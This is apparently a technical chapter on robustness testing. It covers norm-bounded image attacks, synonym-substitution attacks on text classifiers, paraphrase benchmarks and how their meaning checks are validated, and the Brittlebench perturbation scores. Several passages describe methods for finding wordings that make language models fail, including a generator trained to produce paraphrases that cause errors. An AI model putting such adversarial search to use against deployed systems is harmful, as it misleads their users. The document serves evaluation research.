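Researchers use norm bounds mainly because they are exact. Two teams testing the same claim can agree on whether an altered picture was allowed, and Cohen and colleagues needed an exact bound for their proof. When the bound is small, an altered picture also probably keeps its true label, so nobody has to judge each one by eye.

Real attackers don't have to stay within such bounds. Someone hiding malware can change any amount of the file as long as the program still works. A sticker on a road sign changes a small area a lot. If it covers 2% of a 224 by 224 picture and changes each colour value there by half the full range, the Euclidean norm of the change is about 27 and the largest change is 127 grey levels. Both are far beyond the ImageNet bounds of 3.0 and four grey levels that Scionis and colleagues used, so a classifier could resist every attack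 within those bounds and still misread the sign.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm bounds are a poor match for real threats, but argue that they are still useful because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is plausible for an attacker who can edit the image file, since that attacker can make small changes. It is less convincing for the sticker, because a person with a printer cannot set each pixel exactly, and the camera will blur whatever they print. A failure within a norm bound is therefore a clear warning about attackers who control the pixels. For other attackers, testers have to try the changes those attackers could make. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with rotations, shifts and common corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C whenever designers present a defence as a general improvement in robustness.

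## Paraphrase tests: checking that the reworded question means the same

An attack that stays within a small norm bound probably leaves an image's true label unchanged. Text has no such bound, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A tester who rewords a question therefore has to check that the correct answer is still the same. Otherwise, the test may mark a model wrong for answering the new question correctly.

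### Word substitutions that changed the meaning

Two well-known attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review, in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although many readers would also call the new sentence negative.

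Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether such changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid change. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. These averages do not show what share of the examples changed meaning. A grammar checker found more errors after the change than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples, 32% of GeneticAttack's, and 38% overall.

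TextFooler represents words and sentences as vectors and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Morris and colleagues then tightened the attack's limits by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring 0.98 for whole sentences, and adding a grammar checker.

| Reviews | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
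|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp businesses | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes films | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Strict limits also reject some good rewordings, so this doesn't prove that most of the original examples were invalid. But it shows how much a success rate depends on the limits. With only the limit on word similarity removed, the attack again succeeded on 53% to 87% of inputs. Loose limits had also distorted an earlier comparison, in which TextFooler was reported to succeed more often than GeneticAttack. With the same limits for both, GeneticAttack's search method did slightly better.

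In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks. They state in their summary that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their description of the filtering doesn't support this. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, because the examples failed to fool two other models or changed more than 15% of the words. An example that fools only one model can still be a good paraphrase.

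Human annotators judged the rest. Of these, 30% to 40% were rejected because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the agreed label differed from the original. So 50% to 70% of the examples that people read were unusable, and the share among those they didn't read is unknown. The known share is still far too high for a test whose score assumes that every label is right.

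### Filtering paraphrases before the test

Language models can now rewrite a whole question instead of swapping words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used such paraphrases to test 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen 3. It took 1,129 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

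GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each prompt included a hint to either change the structure, such as by reordering the clauses, or use a particular tone, such as formal or casual. It also included an instruction not to change the meaning, intent or sentiment.

A word-overlap filter then removed near copies. It divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and keeps only paraphrases that score below 0.8. If a ten-word question and its ten-word paraphrase share eight words, the overlap is exactly 0.8 and the filter removes the paraphrase. It also removes any paraphrase that only rearranges the original words, because the overlap is 1, even if the meaning is the same.

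Each paraphrase then went through two checks on meaning. GPT-4.1-mini judged, yes or no, whether it had the same intent and meaning as the original, with no constraints added or removed. A smaller model then scored entailment, or whether one text follows from the other, and the paraphrase needed at least 0.75 in both directions. Testing both directions helps catch paraphrases that lose information. For example, "Ann bought three red apples" entails "Ann bought three apples", but not the reverse. Entailment is less clear for questions, which are neither true nor false, so the score is only a rough guide.

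Five annotators then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues take this agreement as confirmation that the paraphrases they kept have the same meaning as the originals. If all these pairs had passed the filters, the annotators rejected between 2% and 7.6% of the accepted paraphrases, depending on the dataset.

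### Stable averages and unstable answers

Each model answered every wording once, with random sampling switched off, so any change in the answer came from the wording. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers were much less stable. In the table, the majority verdict is the most frequent verdict across all wordings of a question.

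| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording (%) | Average accuracy over wordings (%) | Accuracy of majority verdict (%) | Majority differs from original verdict (%) | More than one verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
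| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 47.2 |

In the third row, the verdicts for the original wording and for the majority differ on 23.1% of the questions, but accuracy is the same because the gains and losses cancelled out.

The two factual benchmarks have three verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Faghih and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe such figures on these benchmarks as models alternating between correct and incorrect answers. On SimpleQA, Qwen 3 1.7B was correct on 1.1% of the original questions and 0.6% by majority, so at most 1.7% of all questions can have a change that involves a correct answer. The other changes, on at least 20% of the questions, are switches between a wrong answer and no answer. These switches matter to users because a wrong answer can mislead them, but they don't show that the model knew the answer under one wording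 and not under another.

The share of questions that a model got right in at least one wording is better evidence that its knowledge depends on wording. For some models, this share was about 30 points above their ordinary accuracy. Faghih and colleagues tried to recover this knowledge by asking seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Qwen 3 8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% correct and from 48.3% to 76.3% wrong, so the main effect was that it attempted more questions.

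On GSM8K, faulty paraphrases may explain part of the loss. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, although their original accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%. Annotators objected to 7.6% of the GSM8K question-paraphrase pairs, and if those paraphrases had different correct answers from the originals, every model would lose a few points. When scored by the majority verdict across paraphrases, which a few bad ones hardly affect, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Occasional mistakes by the models would produce the same pattern, so these results don't prove that the paraphrases were at fault.

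Faghih and colleagues tested the suspicion by repeating the GSM8K experiment with GPT-5 as a second judge of meaning, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which the majority differed from the original verdict fell only slightly for Llama 3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%. It fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Their conclusion that the findings do not depend on how strict the filter is holds for the weaker models, but a third to a half of the instability in these two stronger models disappeared. Only 10 to 15 questions account for the change, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

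Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more stable. Today's best models are far stronger than any of the 13, so these instability rates probably do not apply to them.

### One prompt and no human check

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used a simpler method on a larger scale. They tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they gave GPT-4o mini a single prompt asking for five paraphrases that kept the meaning and avoided negations. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

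The paper reports that GPT-4o mini refused 31 of 53,966 questions, mostly because explicit language or other content triggered its safety mechanisms. This is 0.057%, more than 140 times the 0.0004% the paper prints. The paper's table lists 52,966 questions, and its rows imply only 13 refusals, or 0.025%. Under either count, the refusals are too few to affect the averages.

The lack of a human check is more serious. Lunardi and colleagues say that the paraphrases need further validation, but they offer three pieces of indirect evidence. Models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, the order in which the paraphrases were added made little difference, and average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. None of this shows that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and a paraphrase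 that changes the question would increase it too. Equal accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases shows only that they were about equally good or bad.

On average, models changed their answer across the six wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. To compare scores, Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and reworded questions. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the mixtures, five scored about the same and one lower.

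The size of the drop is hard to establish. Average accuracy is 0.54 on the paraphrases. On the original questions, it is 0.59 if the six benchmarks are weighted equally and 0.55 if every question is weighted equally, so the average drop could be anywhere from about one to five percentage points.

Rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of the models. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between original and reworded scores was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so the order changed for fewer than about 5% of pairs of models. This is partly because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a drop of a few points cannot reorder models that far apart. The result is weaker evidence on whether a benchmark can separate two models with similar scores.

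Lunardi and colleagues also found that among the smaller models, the less accurate ones were more consistent, which they could not fully explain. There is a possible reason in their table, where four models have identical scores on all six benchmarks, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. This would happen if all four always chose the same option, in which case rewording a question would never change their answers.

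They suggest that models may have memorised the original questions of older benchmarks, which would also make accuracy fall after rewording. But the correlation between this fall and benchmark age was weak and not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often get a paraphrase right after getting the original wrong, which memorisation cannot explain. Faulty paraphrases could also cause a drop, and this study had no human check to rule them out.

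### When one model writes and judges

A model that both writes and checks a paraphrase may misread the question, write the misreading into the paraphrase and then approve it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged their meaning, helped to grade the answers to the factual questions and was one of the 13 models tested. On both mathematics benchmarks, its majority verdict differed from its original verdict less often than any other model's. This may be because the paraphrases were in its own phrasing, but it also had the highest original accuracy on both benchmarks, which could explain the result too.

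Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested guard models, which decide whether an AI system's response is safe. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and judged them. According to the main text, this judge had over 90% precision on very similar sentences, meaning that over 90% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. The appendix reports lower precision at the working threshold. Of 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the judge accepted 301, and only 193 of those (64%) had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Precision reached 92% only when the judge had to be at least 98% confident, and it then accepted just 24 pairs and missed more than 93% of the equivalent ones.

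It would be wrong to infer that 36% of the paraphrases in the study were bad. Only a quarter of the pairs in the test set were equivalent, whereas most paraphrases written on request probably are. The judge accepted 57.1% of the equivalent pairs and 10.4% of the others. If 90% of the candidate paraphrases were good, the good share of those accepted would be

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.571}{0.9\times 0.571+0.1\times 0.104}\approx 0.98$$

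A judge's precision therefore depends on what it has to judge, and testers should measure it on a sample of their own paraphrases.

A paraphrase has to preserve the correct answer for the task, and some published examples may not. Pinneri and Louizos treat "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as equivalent to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that", but only the former implies that the request was unsafe. In another pair, a formal statement that people are required to return to their own countries becomes a blunt demand that they go back, and a guard model's safety score falls from 0.50 to 0.02. A guard model should take tone into account, so the change of score may be right. The same change of tone would be harmless in a factual question.

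Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, show how to check a model that both writes and rates the paraphrases. They tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They first compared Gemma 3 27B's similarity ratings with human ratings of existing sentence pairs, then used Gemma to write the paraphrases and rate their similarity to the originals. Three other models rated the same paraphrases. Gemma's ratings averaged 4.26 out of 5, and the other models' averaged 4.22, 4.52 and 4.68, so there is no sign that Gemma rated its own paraphrases too generously.

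In their comparison with human ratings, the average correlation across three candidate judges was 0.83 for texts of fewer than five words but 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more. A judge that works well on short factual questions may therefore be less reliable on long arithmetic problems.

### How a few bad paraphrases distort a worst-case score

Suppose that each paraphrase has a 5% chance of changing the correct answer, independently of the others. With five paraphrases per question, the share of questions with at least one bad paraphrase is

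$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.226$$

or about 23%. Now take a model that always answers correctly the question it actually receives. If the test still expects the original answers, this perfect model will score 95% on average over the paraphrases but only 77% if it has to be right on all five. A majority vote over the five hardly suffers, because at least three of them would have to be bad, which happens on about 0.1% of questions.

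| Share of paraphrases that are bad | Questions affected, five paraphrases each | Questions affected, eight each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 33.7% |
| 8% | 34.1% | 48.7% |

More paraphrases make a worst-case test more demanding, but they also make it more sensitive to errors in the test itself.

Treating bad paraphrases as independent is a simplification, since a question that is hard to reword tends to produce several. If 5% of all paraphrases are bad and each question has five, the share of affected questions can range from 5%, if every affected question has five bad paraphrases, to 25%, if each has only one. For GSM8K, with about 8.4 paraphrases per question and 7.6% of them doubtful, independence would give 49% of questions at least one doubtful paraphrase. But GPT-4.1 received differing verdicts across paraphrases on only 15% of questions.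 Either the doubtful paraphrases were concentrated in fewer questions, or many of them left the answer unchanged.

Bad paraphrases also distort the results of strong models more than those of weak ones. If a share $q$ of paraphrases is bad and the model errs on a share $e$ of the good ones, then bad paraphrases account for

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)e}$$

of the apparent failures, provided that each bad paraphrase produces one. With $q$ at 5%, this is 15% for a model that errs on 30% of good paraphrases, but 84% for a model that errs on 1%. A human check of randomly chosen paraphrases can look reassuring, with 95% valid, while most of a strong model's recorded failures are mistakes in the test. Testers therefore need to check the failures separately.

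### Paraphrases trained to cause errors

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to find wordings that make models fail, whereas the generators described so far aimed only to reword the question. They started from a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, and rewarded it for paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from one another. In a second stage, they also rewarded it when another model answered the paraphrase wrongly. A paraphrase received no reward if the judge model, DeepSeek-V3, classified its meaning as changed.

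The resulting error rates describe a worst-case search and not the experience of ordinary users. Even the prompt asks for confusing styles, such as double negatives and nested clauses, whereas Lunardi and colleagues told their generator to avoid negations. Yu and colleagues report how often a single paraphrase caused an error, and how often at least one of five did. These are their results on TruthfulQA:

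| Model tested | Error on one paraphrase (%) | Error on at least one of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.2 | 14.6 |

Both columns cover only questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. Paraphrasing can therefore only lower the score. The figures omit questions that a model got wrong at first and right after rewording, so they don't measure the drop in overall accuracy.

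Yu and colleagues also had people check 500 paraphrases of 100 questions. Counting one paraphrase per question, people accepted 83%, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% on the full set. If the sample is typical, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly approved at least 4.5 of every 100 paraphrases, or about 5% of those it accepted. The gap could be due to chance, since people checked only 100 questions. If it is real, wrongly approved paraphrases could account for most of GPT-5's 6.2% error rate but only a small part of Llama's 55.1%.

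Training the generator made less difference than the method's name suggests. With a single paraphrase, an untrained DeepSeek-V3 given the same prompt caused errors in Qwen2.5 7B on 50.8% of questions, compared with 45.5% for the trained generator. When only the worst of five paraphrases counted, the trained generator was slightly ahead, at 85.8% against 84.5%. The trained generator is a much smaller model, so training did help it catch up, but a strong model with a suitable prompt can perform about as well without that training.

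The same kind of paraphrase can also serve as training data. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on their generator's paraphrases and tested it on new questions from the same source, SimpleQuestions. Training made the model more consistent but did not increase the number of questions it could answer. The share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%.

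### Rewrites that add false content

Some tests change what the prompt asserts as well as how it is worded. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) compared these two kinds of change in medicine. They tested four small models on 100 items from each of three datasets: research questions, medical exam questions and tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, which the models had to classify as for, against or neutral.

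One version of each prompt replaced medical terms with everyday words from a standard vocabulary, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. The other version kept the original wording but put a false health claim in front of it, together with a warning that evidence did not support the claim. This lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Only the first version is an attempt at a paraphrase, because the false claim adds information, though the correct answer should still be the same.

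A clinic whose patients use lay terms needs the 1.4-point figure, and one whose patients repeat rumours needs the 7.2-point figure, so an average of the two would not describe the risk at either clinic. Both figures are rough. The paper reports that the confidence intervals with and without the false claim do not overlap, but in its table this is true only of Mistral 7B, which fell from 57.7% to 45.3%. Because the models answered the same questions in both versions, a paired comparison might still show that smaller differences are real.

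The largest losses were on the tweets, where Qwen2.5 7B lost 19 points. In one example, the added claim was that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine. A model that takes this claim to be part of the tweet has reason to classify the tweet differently, but its error is misreading the prompt rather than believing the claim. Even the everyday wording sometimes changed more than the style. In an exam question about a patient with lupus, new names for the diagnostic tests broke the link between the question and the answer options, and two of the four models went from right to wrong.

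The supposed source of a false claim matters too. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models received a patient's complete clinical evidence and then a wrong diagnosis. On a private set of dermatology cases, their final accuracy averaged 61.0% when the diagnosis came from a layperson and 34.1% when it came from a clinician. To rule out other differences in wording as the cause, the experimenters changed only the description of the source and retested GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy was 71.8% with the layperson and 64.9% with the clinician. The description of a test that adds false content therefore has to include the claim, who makes it and whether the prompt contains a warning.

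### What a paraphrase test must document

The studies differ widely in how they checked their paraphrases.

| Study | Writer of the paraphrases | Automatic check of meaning | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Same model, then entailment in both directions | About 1,250 pairs |
| Lunardi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | None beyond the instruction in the prompt | None |
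| Pinneri and Louizos | Qwen 1.5 4B | Same model | Judge compared with human ratings of other sentences |
| Frank and Afli | Gemma 3 27B | Same model, with three others as a cross-check | 50 pairs in each of several languages |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained Qwen2.5 3B | DeepSeek-V3 | 500 pairs |

A report should give the name and version of the model that wrote the paraphrases, since a company can update a model without changing its name. It should include the prompt, because instructions to avoid negations and instructions to use double negatives lead to very different tests. It should also give the sampling settings, which control how much the paraphrases vary from run to run. Yu and colleagues, for example, used a temperature of 0.7 and restricted each choice to the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability. Frank and Afli repeated their paraphrasing six times. The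 scores usually varied by less than a point, but on one biomedical dataset the standard deviation for one model was 2.2 points.

Readers need to know each filter's threshold and how many paraphrases and questions it removed. If questions that are hard to reword lose all their paraphrases, they drop out and the test becomes easier. Readers also need the number of paraphrases left per question, because a model has fewer chances to fail when it sees fewer wordings. In one of the stricter versions of the GSM8K experiment, a second judge reduced the average from 8.4 to 4.4. Under the scoring rule of Yu and colleagues, a rejected paraphrase cannot count as a failure, so a generator that writes more bad paraphrases can make the tested model look more robust.

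A report of the human check should say how many people judged each pair of questions, how the testers chose the pairs and what they asked the judges. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes to sentences that differ by only one crucial word. Testers should instead ask whether the correct answer is still the same, and their sample should include paraphrases on which the model failed.

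Finally, testers should release every original question, paraphrase and answer. Lunardi and colleagues released theirs, so anyone can still do the human check that their study lacks and recalculate the drops without the faulty paraphrases.

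## Brittlebench: scoring a language model across rewordings

Chatbot users misspell words, leave out small ones and paste in stray spaces, and a paraphrase test covers none of these errors. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, March 2026, revised October 2026) combines such errors with paraphrases in one benchmark. It changes questions from existing tests in 15 ways that should not affect the answer, and compares models' scores before and after.

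| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted stop words (common words such as "the"), spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt |
| Context augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory restatement |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

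Six of the eight source benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The other two, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, require written answers. The models tested are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight (downloadable) models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

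The invariant is the correct answer, so a change must preserve both that answer and the information needed to reach it. In a check of 2,400 changed questions, all but five (99.8%) met this standard. The check covered only the four word-level changes most likely to damage a question, so it doesn't show whether the paraphrases meet it. Three annotators rated the paraphrases, and 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, but they rated the quality of the paraphrase, not whether the correct answer still held.

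### Four scores from one table

Suppose a model answers four questions in their original form and after three changes, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

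The largest drop is the accuracy on the original questions minus the lowest accuracy under any change in a group. The range is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, and the published ranges include the original questions as a condition. Both measures are zero here, although half the questions have unstable answers. The largest drop applies the same change to every question, so it is less strict than worst-case robustness, which uses the worst change for each question and would score the model at only 25%.

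The third score compares the ranking of several models before and after a change. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same.

The fourth score splits the variance of the answers. If $Y$ is 1 or 0, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the form of the prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

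Item difficulty is the variance of the averages in the last column:

$$\frac{0.5^2+0+0+0.5^2}{4}=0.125$$

Prompt sensitivity is the average of the variances within each row. Rows 1 and 4 never change, so they have a variance of 0, and rows 2 and 3 each have 0.25:

$$\frac{0+0.25+0.25+0}{4}=0.125$$

The two parts add up to 0.25, the variance of all 16 answers. Prompt sensitivity accounts for half of this variance, a share that Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score. A model that got questions 1 and 2 right and questions 3 and 4 wrong in every form would have the same accuracy but a brittleness score of 0.

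### Losses by group

The table shows the largest drop in each group in the October version, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Context augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
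| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |

Word-level changes hurt every model's performance, while paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. An average over the groups would hide this difference. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also found that a model can be stable under paraphrase but unstable when the answer options are reordered. It recommends reporting results separately for each model, dataset and kind of change.

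The range also includes score increases. No kind of paraphrase lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score, but its range was 3.23 points, so at least one kind raised the score by about that much.

The confidence intervals are wide because they come from resampling only six benchmarks. For word-level changes, they run from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the table alone doesn't establish that Claude is more robust.

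GPT-5 scored 74.0% on the original questions and between 73.2% and 74.8% with padding. Typos and deleted stop words lowered its score to about 65%, but nine other changes, from spaces around punctuation to complete paraphrases, all left it between 68.3% and 70.4%. The three kinds of paraphrase differ by only 1.1 points, so most of the 5.66-point loss is common to all three. The nine changes are so different that they would be unlikely to lower the score by almost the same amount by coincidence. Those runs may all have differed from the original run in some other way, such as in their instructions or in how the answers were read. Memorised questions are a less likely cause, because adding a persona leaves the question's text intact and still lowered the score by 4.0 points. A tester could check by rerunning the original questions in exactly the set-up used for the paraphrases.

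#### Two versions, two maximum losses

The March version gives a maximum loss of about 12%, for Qwen3 4B with line breaks around the prompt. The October version gives about 21%, for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt. In the March version, the same quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 2.6 points, or 0.4 when the prompt included worked examples. The weights of a published model do not change, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the test. Readers therefore need to know which version a Brittlebench figure comes from.

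Both maximums exclude the written-answer benchmarks, where some losses were far larger. Word-level changes reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval from 47.6% to 1.8%. Each HumanEval question contains the beginning of a program, and the scoring runs the finished program. If the typos and merged words changed that code, the program could fail regardless of what the model added, and the change would have broken the invariant. On GSM8K, by contrast, adding context raised the same model's score from 53.8% to 65.6%.

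### The more changes, the larger the drop

The largest drop tends to grow with the number of changes tried. If no change had any real effect, but chance moved each measured accuracy with a standard deviation of one point, the largest of three drops would average 0.85 points, the largest of six 1.27 and the largest of fifteen 1.74. The word-level group has six changes and the other groups have three each, so its largest drop would tend to be bigger even if its changes did no more harm.

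Chance variation of this size can't explain a loss of 6.49 points, but real differences between the changes also raise the largest drop. For Claude Opus 4.5, spaces around punctuation lowered the score by 0.2 points, typos by 4.3 and runs of spaces by 6.5. The average drop over the six word-level changes is 3.2 points, about half the 6.49 in the table. Adding a harsher seventh change could raise the largest drop again, even with the same model. Combining changes gives testers many more ways to find a large drop. Romanou and colleagues found pairs that lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the order of the two changes affected the result.

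Romanou and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the small drops in score on paraphrased questions. Models may cope well with rewording, or GPT-4o's rewrites may be easier for models because the language is more standard. In the March results, most of the open-weight models scored slightly higher on paraphrases than on the originals, which fits the second explanation. Paraphrases written by people would help to decide between the two explanations.

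### What counts as a changed ranking

A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This sounds hard to reconcile with the stable rankings that Lunardi and colleagues found, but the two results measure different things. Six models form 15 pairs, and one reversed pair is enough to change the ranking. If each pair had only a 5% chance of reversing, independently of the others, the ranking would still change with probability

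$$1-0.95^{15}\approx 0.54$$

Some of the models also had nearly equal scores. With worked examples in the prompt, the average accuracies of Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B differed by 0.01 points, so almost any perturbation could reverse their ranking.

The rank correlations are more informative because they show how much the ranking changed. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six lowers the correlation to 0.94. Without worked examples, the correlation averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, which is a little more change than one swap. It averaged 0.63 for line breaks around the prompt, a substantial reordering. With worked examples, 11 of the 14 listed changes had correlations of 0.90 or more.

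### Reading the brittleness score

Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares, or brittleness scores, are hard to compare because they also depend on accuracy. If a model gets five of 100 questions right in half the prompt forms and wrong in the rest, its score depends on how it does on the other 95. The score is 51% if it always gets all 95 right, but 5% if it always gets 50 of them right and 45 wrong. Reporting the prompt-sensitivity variance itself, which is 0.0125 in both cases, avoids this problem.

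The score also depends on the set of changes, since a harsher set raises it. It does not count cases where the model switches from one wrong answer to another.

On MMLU and GPQA, more than half the variance came from prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar competence on these benchmarks and now differ mainly in robustness. Guessing is at least as good an explanation for GPQA, which was still difficult for the nine open-weight models tested in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026). If small details of the prompt decide which option a guessing model picks, nearly all of its variance will count as prompt sensitivity.

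### Changed answers and sampling noise

Question 2 in the small table was right, wrong, right and wrong in its four forms. The changes may have caused this, or the model may simply get that question right half the time, whatever its form. With one run per form, nobody can tell these cases apart. The general formula therefore has a third part, the variance between runs with the same question and the same prompt:

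$$\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid D,P)\big]$$

Brittlebench scores open-weight models on multiple-choice questions by the probability they assign to each option, so repeating a run should give the same result. The commercial models write out their answers, and Brittlebench ran each prompt only once. The prompt-sensitivity variance for the commercial models is therefore an upper limit, because it may include sampling noise.

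The amount of noise depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) ran the same prompts many times. The choice of prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in the originality of the responses, and repeated runs of the same model explained 10.6%. For fluency, the prompt explained only 4.2% and repeated runs explained 33.7%. A tester who collected one response per prompt could easily have mistaken the variation between runs for an effect of the prompt.

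Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the noise and subtracted it. They put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented vocabulary in front of up to 500 questions per benchmark. This is irrelevant context and not a rewording, so it most resembles Brittlebench's context augmentation. Each question had 20 runs without the added text and two runs with each of ten different texts. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy on question $i$, their instability score is

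$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Gains and losses can't cancel in this average, so random variation between runs also raises it. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of 20 runs differ by about 13 points on average even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 experiments using only the runs without added text to estimate how much instability would appear by chance. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage points.

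| Model | Change in average accuracy | Observed instability | Expected from noise | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
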